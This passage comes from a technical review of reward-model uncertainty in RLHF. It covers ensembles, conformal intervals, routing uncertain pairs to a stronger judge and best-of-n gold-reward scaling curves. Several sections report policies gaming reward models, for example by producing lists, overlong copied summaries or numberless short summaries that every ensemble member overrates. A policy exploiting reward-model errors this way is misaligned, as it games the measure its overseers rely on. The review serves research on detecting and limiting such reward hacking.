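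The ranking score depends heavily on this choice. To illustrate, we can give every response an error bar of 0.5 in the earlier calibration example, which had 1,000 comparisons with score differences of 0.2, 1.1 and 2.9.

| Multiplier | Confident predictions (intervals do not overlap) | RS₀.₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The error bars are identical in every row, but the score at the linear head's multiplier is almost twice the score at the small heads' multiplier. Some of the linear head's lead could therefore come from its narrower intervals. Its lead could also be understated, since another multiplier might have given it an even better score.

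The linear head probably needed a small multiplier because its intervals include uncertainty about each prompt's constant. That uncertainty is much larger on some prompts than on others, but the multiplier shrinks every interval by the same factor. On prompts where it is large, the intervals for two responses may still overlap even when there is little uncertainty about which response is better.

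A fairer comparison would vary the multiplier for each method and plot confident mistakes against confident correct predictions. The plot should also include an ordinary reward model with a constant error bar, whose predictions count as confident whenever the two scores are far enough apart. If a method's curve does not beat that baseline, its error bars add no useful information beyond the scores.

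Accuracy also affects the ranking. If a model is confident on 60% of its correct predictions and 40% of its mistakes, raising its accuracy from 60% to 80% without changing those rates lifts RS₀.₂ from 0.22 to 0.35. Skywork backbones had both higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions, so part of the backbone effect is due to better reward models making fewer mistakes.

### What the comparison leaves open

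The search covered 27 candidate settings for some methods and nine for others, so the first group had more chances to get a lucky result on the validation set. At 75% accuracy, 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of 1.4 points, so luck could easily decide between similar settings. Testing on RewardBench keeps the inflated validation scores out of the final results, but it doesn't correct a poor choice of setting.

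The small heads beat the linear head only on UltraFeedback, which is also the dataset on which the study tuned every method. Perhaps the small heads are better after careful tuning, while the linear head works better with settings from another dataset. This is a guess, since there are only three training sets, but it would matter to a developer choosing between the two heads.

Moving from UltraFeedback to RewardBench is a real distribution shift, but unlike optimization, it does not favour responses that the tested reward model overrates. In the running example of 90 ordinary and ten odd responses, a random test set contains one odd response in ten, whereas best-of-100 selection without a penalty picks an odd one two times in three. A method could therefore fail on nearly every odd response and still do well on the random test.

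The study does not cover Laplace-LoRA or ensembles whose members have separate backbones. It therefore cannot show whether varying more of the network within a Laplace approximation helps, or whether separate pretraining would have given the error bars that the small heads lacked at 32 billion parameters. Its results best support starting from a model already trained to judge responses when adding a Bayesian head or small heads to a fixed embedding.

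### Predicting ratings of single responses

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, from June 2026, tests a wider range of methods on numerical ratings. It uses helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and severity levels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. For a fair comparison, the methods start from the same Llama 3 reward model and use heads of the same size.

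The paper's own method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating instead of one number. Suppose these quantiles divide the possible ratings into ten equally likely ranges. For a new response, UARM's interval is the shortest block of k neighbouring ranges, and the width of that block is the error bar. It uses held-out responses to choose the smallest k for which these intervals contain the actual rating 90% of the time. If the predicted quantiles are right, k is about nine.

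This correction step is a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out errors to set the size of intervals. The table below includes two other conformal methods: conformalized quantile regression and CLEAR, which aims to account for both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Each cell gives R² and then mean squared error on the half of the responses that the method marks as most certain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
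|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, random half | 0.357 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 1.481 | 0.850 / 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 / 0.437 | 0.607 / 0.949 | 0.863 / 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 / 0.433 | 0.632 / 0.473 | 0.881 / 0.110 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 / 0.432 | 0.623 / 0.406 | 0.881 / 0.147 |
| CLEAR | 0.521 / 0.396 | 0.770 / 0.432 | 0.940 / 0.060 |
| UARM | 0.543 / 0.387 | 0.794 / 0.383 | 0.985 / 0.013 |

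Whether dropout or the ensemble does better depends on the dataset and the measure. Their squared errors are nearly equal on HelpSteer. The ensemble's squared error is half of dropout's on UltraFeedback, but 50% higher than dropout's on PKU-SafeRLHF. The ensemble has the higher R² on all three datasets.

The two measures disagree because the ratings vary more in some of the selected halves than in others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the rating variance implied by the squared error and R² is about 1.2 for a random half, 0.9 for the ensemble's half and 0.5 for dropout's. As on HelpSteer, dropout picked responses whose ratings varied less.

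The same calculation explains most of the ensemble's success on UltraFeedback. Its squared error on the half it selected is less than a third of its error on a random half. The variance of the ratings fell from about 3.4 to 1.3, while the share of variance the model failed to explain fell only from 44% to 37%. The ensemble mainly identified responses with similar ratings. This helps a developer who wants to know which predictions will be close to the rating, but it is weak evidence that the ensemble recognizes unfamiliar responses.

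UARM has the best result in every column, and less of its advantage comes from selecting easy examples. The half of UltraFeedback it selects has a rating variance of about 1.9, higher than the half the ensemble selects, and UARM still has the lower error. But UARM also trains its predictions differently, using the median quantile as the score, and the table does not include its error on a random half.

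Every test set comes from the same dataset as the training data, so the results provide little evidence about performance under distribution shift. The paper lists a variational Bayesian last layer, which is related to the linear head that did well in *RewardUQ*, but the table has no row for it. The abstract claims less reward hacking and better alignment, but the experiments measure only offline prediction, and the paper leaves wider tests of online RLHF to future work.

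### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested a distance-aware error bar on data from outside the training distribution. They also used the error bar to send uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before it answers, while the reward model decided the rest.

Their reward model reads both responses at once and predicts the difference in reward. It doesn't score single responses, so the uncertain constant never arises. They trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 comparisons from HelpSteer2-Preference, using each pair in both orders.

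The error bar comes from a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. Spectral normalization limits how far certain layers can stretch the distances between inputs. The final layer then turns the embedding of the pair into a long list of cosines φ, with random frequencies that stay fixed, and fits a linear function g to them. One more pass over the data gives the covariance matrix Σ, with the same p(1 − p) weights as last-layer Laplace. The uncertainty and the predicted difference are

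u = √(1 + c · φᵀΣφ) and difference = g/u

where c is a scaling constant. The list of cosines has about the same length for every pair, so u cannot grow without limit. It approaches a maximum as a pair becomes less like the training pairs.

Most values of u fall in a narrow range and have little effect on the stated probabilities. If g is 2, the preference probability is 84% at u = 1.2 and 80% at u = 1.45. The useful information is the order of the values, which the system uses to choose which pairs to send to the judge.

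Adding the error bar reduced accuracy by less than one point. On average, u was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the training and validation data. RM-Bench tests whether reward models resist differences in style. Xu and colleagues also grouped pairs by predicted difference, and the results show that u carries information beyond how close the two responses are.

Higher uncertainty also went with lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues report correlations of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. These are less weak than they look, because each prediction is either right or wrong, which limits how strong a rank correlation can be. At 87.3% accuracy, the correlation would reach only about −0.58 even if every wrong prediction had higher uncertainty than every correct one.

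The routing results are easier to interpret. The table shows accuracy when the judge decides the most uncertain pairs and when it decides the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
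| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs account for 86% of the improvement the judge could bring. On RM-Bench, the most uncertain 44.1% account for 69%.

Some of this gain could come from detecting a pair's subject rather than the reward model's mistakes. On RM-Bench mathematics, the judge's accuracy is 95.7% and the reward model's is 59.5%, so a router that only detected mathematics would also beat random routing. But the chat category of RewardBench suggests that the error bar provides information beyond the subject. The judge alone scores 95.5% there and the reward model 95.8%, so detecting that a pair belongs to the category gains nothing. Sending uncertain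 pairs to the judge still raised accuracy to 98.3%, while random routing left it at 95.5%. The reward model's uncertainty must have been high on many of the pairs where the judge could correct it.

A stricter test would compare this router with one that sends the judge the pairs whose predicted difference is closest to zero. An ordinary reward model can follow that rule because it needs no error bar. Xu and colleagues argue that small differences often reflect real ties, on which a stronger judge can't help much. Their argument is reasonable, but comparing the router with random selection doesn't test it. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests that u partly measures how hard a comparison is, not only how unfamiliar it is.

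The error bar was less useful where style misled the reward model. On RM-Bench's hard subset, which tests for this bias, the reward model scored 44.9%, worse than guessing. At the largest routing budget, routing by uncertainty closed 94% of the gap to the judge on the easy subset but only 60% on the hard one. The hard subset is probably the better guide to how the error bar would behave under optimization, because training a policy favours polished bad answers, which can look familiar to the reward model.

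Xu and colleagues also used the router during reinforcement learning, with four responses for each of about 20,000 prompts. Only 9.0% of the policy's pairs had an uncertainty above 1.30, compared with 42.5% on RewardBench and 44.1% on RM-Bench. By the model's own measure, the policy's responses were more familiar than the benchmark pairs. The short training run may not have moved the policy far, or the responses may have changed in ways the embedding did not capture. The routing rates alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

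The trained policies differed little. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% when the judge decided a random 17.5% of pairs, and 29.8% when it decided the most uncertain 18.3%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the best policy trained with uncertainty-based routing and the best trained with random routing both averaged 7.71 out of 10. The uncertainty estimate clearly helps to choose which pairs to send to the judge, but there is only weak evidence that this produces a better policy.

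### The same contest in other fields

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising clicks. Calibration worsened for every method as the inputs moved away from the training data, and good calibration on familiar inputs did not guarantee it on shifted ones. Ensembles performed best under shift on most measures. Their members were small networks that did not share a pretrained backbone, so the result does not transfer directly to ensembles of reward models.

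Robot policies are a closer parallel because they are also large pretrained networks given a small amount of further training. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders and used the disagreement between the two copies to estimate uncertainty. They measured how closely the ranking of tasks from most to least uncertain matched the ranking from lowest to highest success rate, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

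| Measure of disagreement | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between actions from independent noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Spread of actions from the same starting noise | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Difference between the networks at the same intermediate steps | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

These policies turn random noise into a movement in several steps, and there are often many good movements. With independent noise, two copies that have learned the same thing still produce different actions, and this variation hides real disagreement between them. Comparing the copies at the same intermediate steps removes the variation. Similarly, taking score differences within each member of a reward model ensemble removes the prompt constant.

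The robot experiments also show that treating every unfamiliar input as dangerous causes false alarms. In one test, detectors had to predict which attempts would fail, in conditions that included altered scenes and new objects. Two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar observations correctly left 58% and 54% of the successful attempts unflagged, compared with 81% for disagreement between policies. Distance-aware error bars for reward models could have the same weakness, since a reward model may score an unfamiliar response correctly. A penalty based on those error bars would then steer the policy away from good answers as well as bad ones.

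Using four copies instead of two raised the failure detector's balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% in the real-world tests (guessing scores 50%). Römer and colleagues also tried replacing the second copy with the first one plus Gaussian noise on its weights, which amounts to one draw from a crude Gaussian posterior around a single solution. With the version of the calculation that needs the least compute, a second copy fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained policy reached 70%, only slightly better than the 68% from a noisy copy with a tuned noise level.

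## Ensembles built on one pretrained model err together

Few groups can pretrain several language models, so most reward model ensembles are finetune ensembles, whose members start from the same weights. In 2022, Gleave and Irving suspected that sharing a starting point makes the members too similar for their disagreement to reveal their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 by pretraining the same language model five times.

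### Disagreement that barely tracks error

Gleave and Irving built ensembles from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. All members of an ensemble started with the same pretrained weights, except that each had a new random final layer. Gleave and Irving then fine-tuned each whole network on comparisons of Reddit summaries, from a training set of about 93,000. They also gave each member its own sample of the data, a technique called bagging, by counting each comparison either twice or not at all with equal probability. As a result, any two members had only about half their comparisons in common.

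*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* first tested whether disagreement among ensemble members could identify the comparisons most worth labelling. At each step, the experiment drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label of one, up to 4,096 labels in total. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement gave no significant gain in accuracy over choosing at random, and two other selection rules also failed to beat random choice. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, which trained its reward networks from scratch, a similar method had reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

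In the oracle test, which measures the error bars directly, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Bagging raised the correlation slightly, but the confidence intervals with and without bagging overlapped. Because the error bars were this weak, active learning's failure can't be explained entirely by causes that would apply even with good error bars, such as all the comparisons being about equally informative.

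A rough calculation suggests that even ensembles of thousands, which Gleave and Irving extrapolate might be good enough, would predict error little better than an ensemble of 42. With Gaussian scores, the standard error of an estimated variance is as large as the variance itself for three members and 22% as large for 42. If the true variance differs between comparisons with a standard deviation equal to its mean, removing all the remaining noise would raise the correlation between disagreement and error from 0.36 to only about 0.38. The same calculation predicts 0.22 for three members, close to the 0.25 that Gleave and Irving found. More members would measure disagreement more precisely, but it appears to be a poor guide to error.

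They could not test their suspicion about the common backbone because they had no ensemble with different backbones to compare. They also described a trade-off in fine-tuning. Staying close to the pretrained model means that each network needs few labels, but it also keeps the ensemble members alike.

### Pretraining the same model five times

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, at 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the resulting reward models for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering chat requests helpfully, and summarizing news without contradicting the article.

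One experiment measured how much reward models overrate responses by having one model pick the best of n summaries and other models score its pick. With 3-billion-parameter models and n = 64, the model that made the pick gave it 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models that shared its pretraining seed gave the pick 2.63, which is 0.25 lower, and models with a different pretraining seed gave it 2.35, which is 0.53 lower. Models with the same pretraining seed therefore shared about half of the overrating measured by models with a different one.

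| Task and model size | Shortfall, same pretraining seed | Shortfall, different pretraining seed | Share of disagreement due to the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 0.08 | 0.28 | 73% |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.16 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 53% |
| Chat, 220M | 0.13 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Chat, 770M | 0.16 | 0.33 | 52% |
| Chat, 3B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 41% |

The chat rows use the best of 32 responses. The last column follows from the math of selecting the highest-scoring response. If scores are roughly Gaussian, the shortfall is proportional to the score variance that the two models don't share. That variance comes only from fine-tuning when the models have the same pretraining seed, and from both pretraining and fine-tuning when their pretraining seeds differ.

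A finetune ensemble's error bars are too narrow because they reflect only the variance from fine-tuning and leave out the variance from pretraining. By this calculation, they are about half as wide as a pretrain ensemble's for the smallest summary models and about 70% as wide for the largest. Neither ensemble's error bars account for mistakes that all 25 models make.

The gap between the two shortfalls persists at all three model sizes, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress, but on chat it fell from 0.23 to 0.13 as the models grew. The pretraining seed's share of the disagreement also fell on both tasks. Three sizes are too few to predict what would happen with the 32-billion-parameter backbones in *RewardUQ*.

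### Better averages, not better error bars

The next test compared ensembles of five reward models with single reward models in best-of-n sampling. The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the selected response to an ordinary one. The last column is for chat with n = 32, and the others are for summaries with n = 64.

| Selection rule | Summaries, 220M | Summaries, 770M | Summaries, 3B | Chat, 3B |
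|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 70.3% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% | 79.7% |

For the largest summary models, the finetune ensemble gained 2.0 points over a single model and the pretrain ensemble gained 4.7. Using different pretraining seeds more than doubled the gain from ensembling. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on these preferences, also rated the pretrain ensemble higher on summaries. On chat, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat single models.

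Subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty contributed little to these gains. It helped by at most one point and lowered performance on chat by nearly two. Averaging five models removes most of the error that differs between them, so the penalty has little left to correct. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the penalty at one standard deviation, so a tuned penalty might have done better.

### Results in reinforcement learning

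Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with different weights λ on the KL penalty, where a smaller λ lets the policy move further. The table shows the larger T5 model's scores for the resulting summaries when each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Reward model size | λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
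|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220M | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 3B | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

The difference is clearest with the 770-million-parameter models. Lowering λ from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse with a single model or a finetune ensemble, but better with a pretrain ensemble. With the smallest reward models, all three overoptimized. With the largest, the two kinds of ensemble did equally well using the mean, but the pretrain ensemble led by 2.43 to 2.21 using the median. The table gives one value per setting and no error margins, so small differences may be noise.

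On chat, the gap was largest with the smallest reward models. At λ = 0.025, the score was −0.35 with a single model, 0.04 with a finetune ensemble and 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble. Subtracting the standard deviation raised the finetune ensemble's score to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's to 0.64.

These scores probably overstate how well all the methods perform, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was evaluating. Scoring the responses with PaLM 2 instead showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point.

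### Mistakes common to all the members

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the trained policies' outputs to look for patterns that optimization had exaggerated. They trained one policy against the pretrain ensemble and a separate policy against each of its members, so they could tell whether a pattern came from one bad member or from all of them.

About 8% of the answers in the chat preference data were lists. After training, lists made up about half of the answers from the ensemble's policy and from the policies of three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original. With every member, the news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

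Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble failed to flag these habits because the policy had moved into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks to have the same problem, because their uncertainty does not grow with distance from the data either, but they tested neither.

The theory did not settle whether members' errors become more alike on unusual responses, and the experiments gave mixed evidence. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged, most of all for models with different pretraining seeds and at low λ. This may be partly because the outputs became more similar in quality, which makes any two rankings agree less. Even so, it suggests that disagreement grows on average as the policy moves away from the training data. But the models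 disagreed too little about lists and long summaries to stop the policy from producing them, and a penalty would have been most useful on those responses.

### Three reasons for agreement

Reward models can make the same mistake because they share pretrained weights, preference data, or an architecture and pretraining corpus. The kind of ensemble determines which of these causes it removes.

| What the members have in common | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble | Models from different families |
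|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Yes | No | No |
| Architecture and pretraining corpus | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Preference data | Yes | Yes | Only if developers train them on the same comparisons |

Comparing finetune and pretrain ensembles isolates the effect of the pretrained weights, but it cannot separate the other two causes, which affect both kinds of ensemble.

Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more from the source, so the reward models probably learned those two preferences from the data and extrapolated them too far. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected chat answers, so the labels gave no overall reason to reward them. This suggests that the reward models' preference for lists came from the architecture or pretraining corpus, although lists may also have appeared alongside some other feature that annotators liked.

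The short news summaries have a different explanation. Those reward models learned to judge whether a summary is consistent with its article, and a short summary makes fewer claims that could be inconsistent. The models may have scored consistency correctly. The mistake was to reward consistency alone, which error bars on the consistency score would not reveal. This also fits the finding that ensembles helped little on this task and that varying the pretraining seed made almost no difference.

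Giving ensemble members different samples of the same preference data does not seem to help much. Bagging did not significantly improve Gleave and Irving's error bars. In an experiment cited by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset and optimized a policy against one of them. The other model's scores also rose, but a gap opened between the two models' scores as the policy moved further from its starting point. In each experiment, all the labels came from the same annotation process, so neither could expose a bias built into that process.

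Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not reveal errors that they all make. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that nothing else in the scores can reveal those errors either, so researchers need outside evidence to find them, such as a human judgment or an exact check of the answer.

### Cheaper ways to make members differ

In some later ensembles, the members have even more in common than in the ones Gleave and Irving built. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward heads on a single frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Sharing the model avoids storing ten separate copies, which would take up about 90 gigabytes, and lets all ten heads score a response in one pass.

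Weight averaging (WARM) saves computation by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had applied it only to models fine-tuned from the same starting point. This is because separately pretrained networks can store the same feature in different units, so averaging their weights position by position would mix unrelated features. WARM may make the reward more accurate, but it produces only one score per response, so it cannot supply an error bar.

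Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to create diversity inside one model. They make eight copies, called "experts", of some of its layers. One expert processes every token (a word or piece of a word), while a router chooses among the other seven, so training can push them towards different kinds of input. After training, they merge the experts into an ordinary network by taking a weighted average of their parameters, in which the expert that processes every token counts for three quarters.

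They trained policies against this merged model, ensembles of four seeds, and a weight-averaged model, all built on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. With four or six active experts, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than the alternatives, but those scores still declined after peaking. The gold model had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models.

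Fu and Xue measured accuracy, gold reward and win rates, but not whether the experts' errors were less correlated. Some of the improvement may also reflect a weak baseline. On comparisons of helpfulness, the ordinary reward model was right only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The average of the seed ensemble was right 55.0% of the time, and the best merged model 57.6%. More reliable training alone could have produced much of that gain.

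### Backbones from different families

Reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen differ in architecture and pretraining corpus as well as weights. Combining them takes much less compute than pretraining new backbones, because these already exist.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models retain biases from the pretrained model they are built on. They had reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models based on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those based on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

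The difference appeared even when Christian and colleagues trained both kinds of model themselves, using the same comparisons and settings. It narrowed during training but did not disappear with 77,000 comparisons. With about 100,000 or more, the gap between models based on Llama and Gemma became small, but models based on Qwen still differed from both.

An ensemble of these models would therefore disagree more where the preference data are scarce, which is where a good error bar should be wider. But these disagreements are about values, and whether "love" should outscore "freedom" has no correct answer, so the experiments cannot show whether the models make different errors.

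Afrin and Shihab estimated error correlations between reward models from different families. Their panel had two models based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They measured each model's error as the difference between its score and that of a fifth reward model, based on Llama. By this measure, averaging the four models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent models would, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.55.

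This estimate may be far too high, as Afrin and Shihab acknowledge, because any error in the fifth model's score, used as the reference, appears as an error in all four of the others. If all five models made independent errors of the same size, the measured correlation among the four models' errors would be 0.5, and they would appear to be worth only 1.6 independent models. The reported result is close to that. Noise in the reference model is a concern because two held-out reference models ranked answers to open-ended prompts in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21. Afrin and Shihab also warn that their panels cannot show whether mixing model families helps, because both of their two-model panels used only DeBERTa.

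A second test avoided this problem by using school mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and ensembles of up to five reward models chose among them. Ensembles of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average. Penalizing disagreement among the reward models gave 10.8% correct, compared with 10.0% for plain averaging of their scores, a difference well within the margin of error. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, which left little room for differences between methods.

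Using graders from several model families did not prevent overoptimization in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). Language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families graded solutions to mathematics problems, and their average grade served as the reward. One of the graders was also the model being trained. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept increasing. The experiment measured only accuracy and reward, so it doesn't show how often the graders made the same mistakes.

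### Direct measurements from language model judges

The best direct measurements of error correlation come from language models prompted to say which of two responses is better. These judges are not trained reward models, but researchers can compare their choices with trusted labels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two judges from one Qwen model with different seeds. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between judges based on different models. The direction matches Eisenstein and colleagues' finding about reward models with a common backbone.

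However, judges from different model families do not reliably make different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' main set of ten judges, errors were more correlated within families than between them on one dataset, but less correlated on another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen judge's errors were more similar to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen judge's.

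Whether models err together may depend more on their accuracy than on their family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but also between more accurate models after accounting for such similarities. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT, Claude and Grok judges were right on about 92% of comparisons, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

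Wrong labels could explain some of that correlation. Suppose several judges make independent mistakes on 5% of comparisons, and 3% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Nearly every judge is marked wrong on each mislabeled comparison, which alone produces a measured correlation of 0.33. For judges that are right only 65% of the time, the same wrong labels produce a correlation of about 0.01. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label noise hardly changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but this does not rule out a large effect among the most accurate ones.

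The errors of the strong commercial judges and the weaker open ones were barely correlated (0.07). Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5% of comparisons, less than the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves.

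## Best-of-n sampling against a simulated true reward

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model, because it involves no training and n alone sets the optimization pressure. Measuring the resulting loss in quality with human raters would be expensive, since the loss may be small and may appear only after thousands of samples per prompt.

### The gold-reward experiment

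Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a gold model, the setup behind the gold-reward curves described earlier. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained on human feedback. It labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

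The researchers shifted the scores so that the initial policy's responses average zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 1 therefore means the selected responses score one standard deviation above the initial policy's average response.

The gold model's labels contain no randomness. If one response scores 0.01 higher than another, the gold model always labels it as better, whereas human annotators would split almost evenly. All the proxy's uncertainty is therefore epistemic, so the experiment can't test whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Training on labels without randomness also makes proxies overconfident, so Gao and colleagues had to rescale their scores afterwards.

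### Measuring the pressure

Researchers usually plot the results against the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation ranks all the responses the policy might write by proxy score and defines u as the share that a given response beats. For a random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. This is about 3.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, going from 3.2 to 8.4 nats takes almost 200 times as many samples.

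The derivation assumes that no two responses are the same. On a prompt with only four equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 4, or 1.4 nats, even with 12,500 samples. The formula is therefore an upper bound in general, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They credit the result to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which also gives a more accurate estimate. The error doesn't affect a comparison of two reward models at the same n, but it can stretch the horizontal axis.

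One large set of responses is enough to estimate the whole curve. Suppose the policy generates N responses to a prompt, sorted from lowest to highest proxy score. The i-th response has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gold score of best-of-n sampling for any n up to N.

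The estimate is least precise at the largest values of n, where overoptimization appears. With N = 12,500, a few hundred responses per prompt carry most of the weight at n = 64, but the top response carries all of it at n = 12,500.

### The fitted curves

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

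The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The table shows an invented best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
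| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 0.80 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, the score stays near its peak over a wide range of n. A study that stopped at n = 64, as the summary experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues did, would show no decline. An uncertainty penalty that holds the score at 1.00 out to n = 12,500 does no better than drawing 150 samples and stopping. A penalty is useful if it raises the peak, or if nobody knows where the peak is.

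Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The exact shape of the curve is less certain for other optimization methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form.

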